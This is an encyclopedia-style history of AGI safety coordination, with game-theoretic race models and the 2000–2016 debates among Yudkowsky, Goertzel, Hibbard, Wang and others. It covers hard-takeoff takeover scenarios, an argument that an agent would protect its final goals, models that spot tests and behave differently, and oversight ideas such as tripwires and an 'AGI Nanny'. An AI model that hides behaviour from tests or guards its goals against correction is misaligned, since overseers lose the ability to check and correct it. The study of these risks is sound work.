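# Organised safety work and coordination among groups pursuing artificial general intelligence

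## What coordinating on safety means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the wide range of intellectual tasks people can do, at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it. Since about 2000, people inside and outside such projects have argued over how to keep it from causing serious harm, and in particular over whether the builders together, each builder alone, or outsiders should do that work.

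Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks. It caught on later, after the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked friends for a title for a book that Springer published in 2007. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, his former employee, suggested the term.

Definitions of AGI still differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines AGI as "AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.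 *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites that wording alongside press reports of a contract in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. These differences matter for coordination because a promise that takes effect when someone comes close to AGI means little until the parties agree on a test for it.

Safety work is research and practice that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people lose control of them or misuse them. Capabilities research, by contrast, makes AI systems able to do more. The Singapore Consensus sorts safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as specified, monitoring and intervening in existing systems, and preparing society for failures. The organisers made the last a separate area in 2026, after a rise in misuse and malfunctions.

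Coordination is any arrangement in which separate groups adjust their actions to fit one another's, from sharing research to agreeing limits on development. Groups that coordinate can still compete. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote it, point out that companies can agree to keep up their spending on safety and still race one another in research and products.

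### From hobbyists to companies

In the 2000s the people who said they were building AGI were mostly hobbyists and academics. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, Ben Goertzel dated the first serious push to build a community to 2005 (*Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*). His partner in that effort was Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. Temple University's introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes researchers who had not yet settled on a common goal or technology.

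That changed after 2012, when deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, began to produce striking results and several large companies described their networks as steps towards AGI. Industry now makes over 90% of notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and a small number of companies, known as frontier labs, make the most capable ones. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists six members of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. China also has large developers, and staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Singapore Consensus.

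The shift from hobbyists to companies made openness riskier. A company worth many billions may lose much more by talking about unfinished work than a researcher with no product to sell. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, with developers increasingly withholding training code and the size of their datasets.

### Forms of coordination

Some forms of coordination ask much more of a group than others. From the least demanding to the most, the main ones are these:

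1. Publishing safety research. A lab describes its methods and results openly, and anyone may use them. This costs staff time and sometimes a trade secret.
2. Sharing warnings of incidents. Labs tell one another about failures and near-misses, which means admitting faults to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, though Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public.
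3. Testing one another's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's models. They used only models already on public release, which Felstead counts as a shortcoming. Opening an unreleased model to a rival would take far more trust.
4. Adopting common standards. Labs accept the same tests, or the same thresholds for unacceptable risk, and each gives up some of its freedom to decide when a model is safe enough to release.
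5. Limiting the pace of development. Labs delay or stop work that they could otherwise turn into products. Under a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models until adequate safeguards existed. By 2026 the idea had support inside the industry, including a July statement on "pacing the frontier" from 1,386 employees of frontier companies, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites.

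The order is rough, since pooling computing power for safety tests, which Felstead also lists, could cost a lab more than signing up to a weak standard. But steps further down the list depend more on what other labs do. A paper on how to test models for dangerous abilities is useful even if no rival publishes one, whereas a lab that slows down alone may hand its lead to somebody less careful.

### Safety research as a public good

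In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate as an example. Ocean fish stocks are not a public good, because a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to others. A satellite network can serve many people at once, but it is not a public good either, because its owner can lock people out.

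Published safety knowledge is much like the climate case. A technique for finding out what a neural network has learned works as well for the tenth lab as for the first, and a lower risk of catastrophe protects even people who did nothing to reduce it.

Markets tend to supply too little of such things. Suppose a safety project costs 10 and would be worth 4 to each of five labs. Together they would gain 20, but no lab will spend 10 to get 4, and each does best if another pays. The economist Kenneth Arrow made a similar argument about inventions in 1962, and *Position* (2025) applies it to frontier AI: others can copy an idea, so private firms invest less in ideas than society would prefer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that a lab has to pay for exploratory research before anyone knows whether it will lead anywhere, and states a strong suspicion that such research is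 undersupplied. That suspicion rests on economists' findings about intangible assets in general, such as algorithms.

Yet safety research is only partly a public good. If one of the five labs would instead gain 12 from the project, it would pay for the project alone and the others would benefit for free. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility for powerful states, and it could also apply to a big company whose customers would leave after an accident. Askell and colleagues agree that customers, courts and regulators give AI companies reasons to be careful. But they think these reasons are weaker than in other industries, because buyers can hardly judge how safe a model is and much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

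The inputs to safety research, such as chips and specialists' time, are also ordinary private goods. A lab can't use the same chips or hours on two problems at once, and it can keep both for itself. It can also keep its findings secret, at least for a while.

Some safety measures also advance capabilities, a harder complication that Blomquist and colleagues call entanglement. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a lab that publishes the method helps its competitors improve their products. In response, the Singapore Consensus looks for "areas of mutual interest", where sharing gives away little competitive edge. It includes certain risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification methods, and compares them with the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing.

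### Two labs, careful or fast

A small example from game theory shows why labs that would all prefer a careful industry might still not get one. Two labs, A and B, are building similar systems, and each chooses to be careful or fast. Being careful takes money and time, while being first brings customers, staff and data. The table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
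|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same holds for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

Now suppose that even one lab going fast creates a risk of disaster that would hurt both, and that the labs take this into account. The expected payoff for going fast alone drops from 4 to 2.5, and the other payoffs stay the same.

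| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A is fast | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by being careful if B is careful, since a payoff of 3 is better than 2.5, but it still does best by going fast if B goes fast. Both labs being careful is now a stable outcome, because neither gains by switching on its own, but so is both going fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma.

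A's trust in B affects A's best choice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. In both games, being careful gives A an expected 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) points, or 1 + 2*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, going fast gives A 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. This is one point more at every value of *p*, so A does better by going fast even if A is certain that B will be careful. In the stag hunt, going fast gives A 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*, so A does better by being careful when *p* is above two thirds.

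Labs in a prisoner's dilemma need enforcement, which means someone has to change the payoffs, for instance with a fine of more than 1 on any lab that goes fast. In a stag hunt, labs need assurance that the other lab is being careful, based on good evidence such as inspections or outside tests. A fine would help there too, but it isn't necessary.

A risk that is really shared would also lower each lab's payoff when both go fast. As long as that payoff stays above 1, the payoff for being careful alone, the game is still a stag hunt. If it falls below 1, being careful gives a lab a higher payoff whatever the other lab does, and the coordination problem disappears.

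Researchers disagree about which game the labs are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. On that view, the same companies could be playing both games at once, and might agree on a common standard but not on a slower pace. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful about a race between states to build AI far beyond human ability. In its model, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice once a state sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too, so inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough. That low threshold depends on the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint. A government or company that thinks the danger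 is small would set that payoff lower, and would need to be much more confident that its rival would hold back.

It also matters how far ahead players look when they weigh the risk. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development scores higher in every round, and two unsafe players score more per round than two safe ones. But unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Two safe players therefore do better if the chance of disaster is above about 13%, but a player who looks only at the current round will miss this.

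Real labs have more than two options. They choose how much to spend on safety, they may cut corners without realising it, and they often cannot tell whether a rival is keeping its word, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a lab can respond to a broken promise the next time. The idea that racers skimp on safety predates these examples; Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled it formally in 2013.

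### Questions in dispute

Joint safety work needs something useful to study, and people have disagreed about whether anyone can study the safety of AGI before it exists. If the dangers depend on details of systems that nobody has built, early work may miss them. The Singapore Consensus describes a related problem, which is that some recent models can recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, making the tests less reliable. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures may require advanced AI. But waiting is also risky, because research takes time and a fast-moving lab may build AGI before the research is done.

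Coordination also involves deciding who should do the safety work. The labs have the models, the computing power and many of the specialists, but they have a commercial interest in what the work finds. Academics, non-profits and governments have less of that interest, but also much less access. The gap in access may be widening, because developers now use AI systems for part of their internal oversight, and the Singapore Consensus warns that even the people running those companies may struggle to check it.

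Coordination also depends on trust between rivals, which becomes harder as their number grows. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has five competitors in the forum alone. Suppose one member thinks each of the five is 90% likely to be careful, independently of the others, and that one hasty lab is enough to spoil the result. The chance that all five are careful is then 59%, below the two thirds required in the stag hunt above.

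## 2000 to 2012: AGI builders and safety advocates argue

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. Yudkowsky, its main theorist, was 20. The institute hoped to bring about the "singularity", which people in this circle understood as the point at which machines smarter than humans begin to transform the world. In a 2001 Foresight Institute notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky said its long-term purpose was to build a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve itself until it was more intelligent than any person. He added that the institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. Friendly AI was his term for AI designed to keep goals that benefit people as it grows more capable. The institute therefore hoped to build such a system before other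 projects did, while also urging them to take safety seriously.

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a first account of how to design such a system, in 2001, and the institute began work on Flare, a programming language to help build it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls realising in late 2002 that AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have ended in disaster if they had worked at all. He resolved to write no code until he knew how to make the result safe. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, but developing a safe AGI remained among its official purposes. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, when it turned towards mathematical research.

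### A small, overlapping community

Builders and safety advocates read the same mailing lists. One was SL4, which began in February 2000 and covered superintelligent AI and existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity). Another was called AGI. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Ben Goertzel (2007) invited SL4's readers to the first full conference on AGI, which he and others were planning.

The conference grew out of a 2006 workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which about 40 researchers attended, according to Temple University. One motive was to attract investors. Goertzel told MIRI that Bruce Klein had failed to find any for their AGI work, and had decided that raising the profile of the whole field would make the search easier. The organisers of AGI-08 (2008), held at the University of Memphis, counted more than 130 people at the conference and more than 60 at the workshop that followed. They devoted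 the workshop to the ethical and social implications of AGI, noting that futurists' discussions of the subject were not always technically well informed. The AGI conference's *Conference Schedule* for the following year lists a talk by Selmer Bringsjord called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All".

The two camps shared a project for a while. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, jointly funded OpenCog, an attempt to build AGI as open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Goertzel held the title of director of research at the institute from 2007 to 2010, but OpenCog was the only research he directed there. The partnership faded after the institute changed leaders in 2009.

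People arguing on these lists often conflated three questions: whether AGI is likely to cause a catastrophe, whether anyone can do useful safety work before AGI exists, and whether an outside body should organise that work. A person's answer to one didn't determine their answers to the others. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought unregulated AI was almost certain to be unsafe but rejected the institute's plan for dealing with it. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity and thought the best way to learn about the danger was to start building AGI.

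### Is the risk real?

Goertzel wrote his main reply to the institute in October 2010, in an essay called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, which the think tank IEET reposted. Readers of his blog had been telling him that anyone who built AGI without a proof of its safety was as good as killing everybody. He had never seen the institute or its supporters lay out a clear argument for this, so he assembled one from their writings and conversation:

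1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into caring little or nothing about people.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. It improves itself again and again, its intelligence shoots up, and people have little hope of stopping it.
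4. A hard takeoff that doesn't start from a provably Friendly design is very likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

If all this is true, anyone who builds an advanced AGI without such a design will probably destroy humanity. Goertzel accepted that the conclusion followed, but he doubted all the claims behind it except the one about random minds. He found that one fairly plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring empathy with it.

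Engineers would try to build a helpful mind rather than pick one at random, so the important question is how bad the result would be if they narrowly failed. The institute's researchers therefore emphasised the fragility of values. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are too complex to specify easily. Goertzel answered that values have changed throughout history, already take many forms, and seem robust. Both views could be right, because societies can survive large changes in what people value, but a machine working from an incomplete list of those values could still leave out something people can't do without.

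The disagreement about takeoff mattered more. In a May 2003 message, quoted by Hibbard (2003) on SL4, Goertzel called it the key division in the whole debate. People would have time for peer review, regulation and other safeguards if AI approached human level gradually, but not if one system suddenly raced ahead. Goertzel expected something in between, "which doesn't really bring much reassurance". By 2010 he thought a hard takeoff very unlikely until some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity.

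Yudkowsky's case depended on rapid self-improvement. In a reply to Hibbard on the two lists, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that programs with large social effects but no capacity for rapid self-improvement were "not the kind of AI I worry about". He said he might write off disputes over such programs as ordinary politics.

Goertzel's strongest complaint was that showing a disaster to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. This is a fair criticism of the Scary Idea, the claim that builders would probably kill everyone, but it does less to show that building is wise. Suppose the chance of a hard takeoff is 30%, and the chance that an unproven design then turns out badly is 50%. The risk of disaster by that route is 15%, which is far too low to support the Scary Idea but far higher than any engineer would accept for a bridge. Goertzel gave no such figures, and said he could not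 estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with any confidence. He weighed the risk against the benefits he expected from AGI, such as cures for disease and protection from other dangerous technologies, and was more worried about malicious people misusing early AGIs.

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, made the more basic objection that the institute had the wrong idea of what an AGI would be. He explained it in April 2012 to Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, in a written exchange, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012). Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. He argued that a system with this ability forms new goals from its experience, and that the goals its designers gave it may stop controlling its behaviour. Muehlhauser replied that only the intermediate goals would change. Citing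 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argued that an advanced agent would protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later.

Nobody could test Wang's view without an advanced AGI. Even if it is correct, it is hardly comforting, because a builder has less control over a system whose goals drift. One reader commented on the dialogue that if making an AGI is like raising a child, people are about to do something they often do badly, with a child whose powers have no familiar limits. The reader thought Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research but no reason to keep funding capabilities research.

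By 2012 the two sides agreed on more than the tone of their arguments suggested. Muehlhauser listed statements that he and Goertzel both accepted, including that AGI is likely this century, that it is a potential existential risk, and that making it turn out well will take careful effort. Wang accepted them too, depending on what "AGI" meant.

### Can safety work come before the systems?

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky compared building AGI without a theory of safety to walking over ground that might hide a landmine. He wrote that the many clever arguments for taking the step all sound less clever after the explosion. His own rule was to wait until he knew the ground was safe.

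Other builders told Yudkowsky that if he delayed, projects with no interest in Friendly AI would overtake him. He answered that he was not "being graded on a curve", because even the most careful project in the world could get it wrong and kill everyone. This is a good reason for a group not to launch a system it believes to be dangerous, but it doesn't settle what the group should do about the others. In the two-lab games described earlier, Yudkowsky's claim would mean that a lab going fast would itself suffer the disaster and so win no prize worth having, but a rival who disagreed about the danger would still have a reason to go fast.

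A commenter under the essay, whom another reader's reply identifies as the AI researcher Shane Legg, raised the same problem and a technical one. The commenter argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Solving it would also probably take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that solved Friendliness before building an AGI was unlikely to be first. Another commenter suggested that if one group finished a theory of Friendliness while another was finishing an AGI, they might be able to combine the two. In response, a third asked how to steer the field so that its best research would be compatible with Friendly AI. Under this approach, the safety group would not have to build the first AGI, but the group that did would have to be willing to use the safety group's theory and have a design compatible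 with it.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce the theory. He pointed out that a proof applies to an ideal computer, while a real computer depends on physics that later scientists may revise. Nobody knows how to turn "friendly to humans" into a goal precise enough to prove things about. He also suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow a proof of safety, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

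Goertzel's essay proposed experiments instead of a proof. Researchers would build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids or video game characters, study their ethics as well as their thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide together whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or do something else. Goertzel recognised that this plan would not satisfy anyone who accepted the Scary Idea, because they would expect one of the toddlers to take off. The dispute about the order of work therefore depended heavily on the dispute about takeoff, since researchers could learn from early systems if progress was slow but might not get a second experiment if the first success led to a sudden jump.

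Wang went further than Goertzel. He held that an AGI's morality would come mainly from education, by which he meant control over its early experience, and that nobody could work out how to educate a system without understanding how it worked. He told Muehlhauser that "if we don't know how to build an AGI", there is no chance of knowing how to make it safe. He expected people to learn mostly by dealing with "baby AGIs", as parents learn from children. He wanted the institute to study a wide range of AGI projects instead of continuing to generalise from a few.

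Muehlhauser answered with a list of open problems and said that most of them did not require knowing how to build an AGI. One was finding out what people actually want, which psychologists and philosophers could study however an AGI turned out to work. Wang closed the exchange without discussing this example. It seems a good one because it shows that some preparatory work was possible, though not that the work would be enough or that builders could use it.

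AI companies today shape their models' behaviour largely by training them on examples and feedback, which is closer to Wang's education than to a proof. But people also design the training, and can study training methods on weaker systems before applying them to stronger ones, so the design and education that Wang distinguished have turned out to be hard to separate.

Wang and Muehlhauser also disagreed about asking others to slow down. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up safety work and slow down capabilities research, so that a safe AGI would come before an arbitrary one. When Wang said that more safety could only come from more research on all related topics, Muehlhauser asked whether that also held for research on making the H5N1 bird flu virus deadlier. Wang replied that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down for safety's sake, though people were free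 to promote their own work.

The institute's side conceded a good deal. Yudkowsky admitted in 2003 that his theory was incomplete and that it alarmed him not to have the full specification. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that Friendly AI might be incoherent, and that "it looks impossible right now". He still favoured research on it because it might be the only way to a good future, and because hard problems often look impossible before someone has the right insight. The builders also made concessions. Wang called AGI safety an important issue and agreed that an AGI's initial goals matter, while Goertzel acknowledged that his experiments might end with a decision to stop.

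### Hibbard's case for public regulation

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the institute had overlooked politics. He thought the values of the most powerful AIs would come from the organisations that paid for them. Companies would build AIs to pursue profit, and governments would build them to pursue political and military power. He argued that only a strong public movement, backed by an agency with powers to monitor AI development, could make these AIs serve everybody. The institute's guidelines instead relied on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get Friendliness right.

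Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and the real danger was accident. He argued that someone who tried to build a selfish AI without deep understanding would fail to control it, so there was no point in fighting over whose values it should have. He also thought that anyone able to build a Friendly AI would understand the prisoner's dilemma well enough to cooperate "in almost any real-world circumstance". But understanding the dilemma does not change its payoffs, which still favour the player who refuses to cooperate. Hibbard said little about how a regulator would recognise a safe design when the designers themselves did not know what one looked like.

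Yudkowsky then challenged him to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard (2003) answered with a draft. Any machine that learned and could perform more than a set number of operations per second, which he guessed at 10<sup>15</sup>, would have to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", the thing its learning worked to increase. It would recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Enforcement would work through several channels:

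- Only a government project could build such machines, or, in a looser version, private projects with a licence and inspectors embedded in their design teams.
- Designers would have to convince the inspectors that a design complied.
- Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters without an inspection certificate, or would be sold only to inspected computing centres.
- Police would look for illegal projects through their demand for computers and experts, and through informers.
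- Treaties would ban military use of such machines and create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

Yudkowsky objected to the happiness rule. Hibbard's reply quotes him as saying that an AI could satisfy it by filling the world with tiny mannequins that looked happy, and would seem to work well until it had the power to do so. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) responded to a similar example that a superintelligent machine would surely be at least as good as people at telling a person from a doll. This doesn't answer the objection, because a machine that had learned to value the look of happiness could know the difference and still prefer the dolls.

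Hibbard's enforcement plan is more workable than the rule it was meant to enforce, because it relies on measuring computing power, which an inspector can do without deciding whether a machine counts as AGI. His figure is out of date, since a single high-end AI chip can now reach about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the low precision such work uses. He wrote that he had no practical experience of regulation and thought the scheme would be counter-productive until some project made a breakthrough, which he expected to be decades away.

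Hibbard also faced the objection that rules would hold back the projects that obeyed them and let a reckless one win. He thought illegal projects would be held back more, because they would have to hide their computers, staff and network use, while large companies and governments would put enormous resources into legal ones. Countries outside the system were a harder case, which he called "a disturbing problem". He could only hope that the world's democracies would build AGI first because they were richer, and that countries would cooperate better by then.

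The institute never had a comparable answer on enforcement. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006), Hibbard asked whether the institute meant to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, how it would get others to use its design. He had already argued that a small non-profit had little chance against Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If the institute did succeed, he expected the government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied to patent an encryption device in 1977. In response, the US government threatened him with prison if he continued or publicised the work.

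### Open or closed development

Goertzel did not trust governments or a single expert group to run the work. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he and Joel Pitt, who worked with him on OpenCog, preferred open development, in which a project publishes its code and ideas, as the developers of the Linux operating system do. They reported that the institute had helped found OpenCog but had since come to prefer closed approaches.

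They argued, as advocates of open-source software usually do, that more people looking at a program will find more of its faults, and that outside theorists can criticise a design only if they can see it. They were also sceptical of any elite that claims to know what is best for everyone. In their view, secrecy gives poor protection even when the elite means well, because outsiders can corrupt its leaders or seize its work by force, and a member can take the secrets elsewhere.

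Openness lets malicious people copy the code. Goertzel and Pitt observed that a lot of dangerous knowledge is already public and that terrorist groups make little use of it, apparently because the people who join them seldom have the skills to turn it into working technology. They admitted they didn't know how much this protects anyone. This lack of skills may protect people less from AGI than from other technologies, because a working AGI could supply the skills.

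Openness also helps coordination by letting rivals see what a project is doing, which removes much of the suspicion that drives a race. But it also makes coordination harder, because an open project cannot promise that everyone who has downloaded its code will hold back. Goertzel and Pitt described their preference for openness as an intuition and conceded that neither approach was a panacea.

They gave more detailed reasons for expecting no government ban. They used "AGI Sputnik" for the moment when some achievement would convince the public that human-level AGI was close. Before that moment, a ban would have to cover profitable software such as search engines and trading systems, because nobody could draw a clear line between those and early AGI. Even a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had failed to agree on tests for progress towards it. Afterwards, countries would see too much to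 gain from AGI to ban it, and research would move faster than diplomacy. Violations would also be hard to detect, unlike nuclear tests, which can be observed from far away. A failed ban could leave AGI to the countries least concerned with ethics.

These are serious difficulties, and later proposals for international limits have had to deal with most of them. They count less against Hibbard's aim of licensing and inspecting the work. His threshold avoided part of the definition problem, and his exemptions for ordinary uses were meant to keep useful software legal.

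### Coordination without a government

Most of Goertzel and Pitt's nine proposals concern how to design and teach a single AGI. Four also relate to coordination among people, projects or AGIs.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted better ways for people with opposed views to agree on the values an AGI should have. They modelled this on a method Adam Kahane had used in South Africa as apartheid was ending, in which opponents worked through possible futures together in detail. Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004 that software should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Goertzel and Pitt preferred that people work this out themselves, with the internet's help.

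They also suggested a community of AGIs with similar ethics, so that if one began to misbehave the others could correct it. They thought this would work best if the AGIs could inspect one another's thinking, but acknowledged that the community might be powerless against a member that suddenly became far more intelligent than the rest.

Another proposal was to develop AGI only as fast as the theory of its ethics, with researchers revising their ideas at each stage. This would require someone to hold back faster projects. A world government could do it, but none existed and the proposal's authors didn't much like the idea. They instead described an "AGI Nanny", a machine of at least human intelligence with wide powers to watch and police the world and no inclination to improve itself. It would leave most science alone but block any premature move towards far more advanced AGI. Once people understood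 enough to go on safely, it would give up control.

The nanny would deal with cheating more thoroughly than any treaty, but it would need to be trustworthy, and the authors believed that no one could guarantee the behaviour of an advanced AGI. They asked how it could come to power ethically and what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. They also foresaw a nanny team racing a more reckless team, with both starting from copies of the same code. The nanny team would have to finish first for the nanny to end the race.

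Goertzel and Pitt's last proposal was to develop AGI sooner. They argued that turning the same ideas into a working system would take longer on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022 or 2032, so an early start would leave more time for ethics to keep up. If everyone waited, a careless group might later rush to develop AGI on much faster machines. The argument works only if starting early doesn't speed up the field as a whole, and an impressive early system could attract money and competitors. Goertzel and Pitt expected exciting results to bring more resources to AGI, though they expected some of the money to go to ethics too.

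Legg's position lay between the institute's and Goertzel's. He shared the institute's alarm about timing. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises a talk Legg gave in London on Halloween 2009, in which he predicted that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain. Some would get promising results and be given the fastest supercomputers of the day, and there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood, who followed AGI research closely, saw no easy response. He thought it would be very hard to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI when they worked independently in many countries, and trusting that AGI would take longer seemed to him reckless.

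In a 2009 blog post on how to fund safe AGI, Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, compared the institute's approach to betting everything on one horse. He proposed a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and bring in new ones, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making its design as safe as possible. This outside organiser would have the close knowledge of designs that Hibbard's critics said regulators lacked, and its funding would give it leverage over developers that the institute did not have. But that leverage would extend only to teams that took its money, and the plan depended on the parent noticing serious progress early enough to act on it.

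## 2009 to 2016: The question reaches universities and funders

Until 2009, most people who argued about the safety of AGI either hoped to build it or belonged to the Singularity Institute's circle. Over the next seven years, mainstream AI researchers and large donors took up the question, and universities began hiring people to work on it.

### The AAAI panel

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. All were established AI researchers, and the panel did not include Goertzel or Yudkowsky. After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of the members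 met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California.

Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments. The chairs liked the association but thought the two situations very different. The biologists had suddenly gained the power to modify genes, whereas progress in AI had been steady and, to many in the field, disappointing.

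Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that panel members were sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. Some wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs' interim report gave no probabilities and little of the reasoning behind that comfort, so outsiders could hardly check it.

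Yet the panel's members also agreed on the value of more research into understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises. Some wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion properly and study how likely it was. For the nearer term, the panel favoured work on systems that can explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to people, and on defences against malicious software that learns. A third group considered who would be liable when an autonomous system caused costly and unforeseen damage.

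The AAAI panel's members mostly doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, but they still thought some safety research was worth doing at the time. People on the mailing lists had often treated the risk of catastrophe and the value of safety research as a single question. Separating the two made the subject easier to take up in a university, because a researcher could work on verification without believing in the singularity. The panel did much less for coordination. AAAI had asked it to consider guidelines for research, but the interim report recommended neither guidelines nor any agreement between research groups.

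### Karnofsky's case against the institute

Holden Karnofsky approached the subject as a funder. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and people kept asking it about the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (2010) published an early view that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed this by phone with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the call. In the transcript that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited, Tallinn says he wants the institute to develop tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if its behaviour departed from the norm. Karnofsky compares this to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn answers that he puts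 the chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, and compares himself to someone with a terminal disease who would rather try a cure too early than do nothing.

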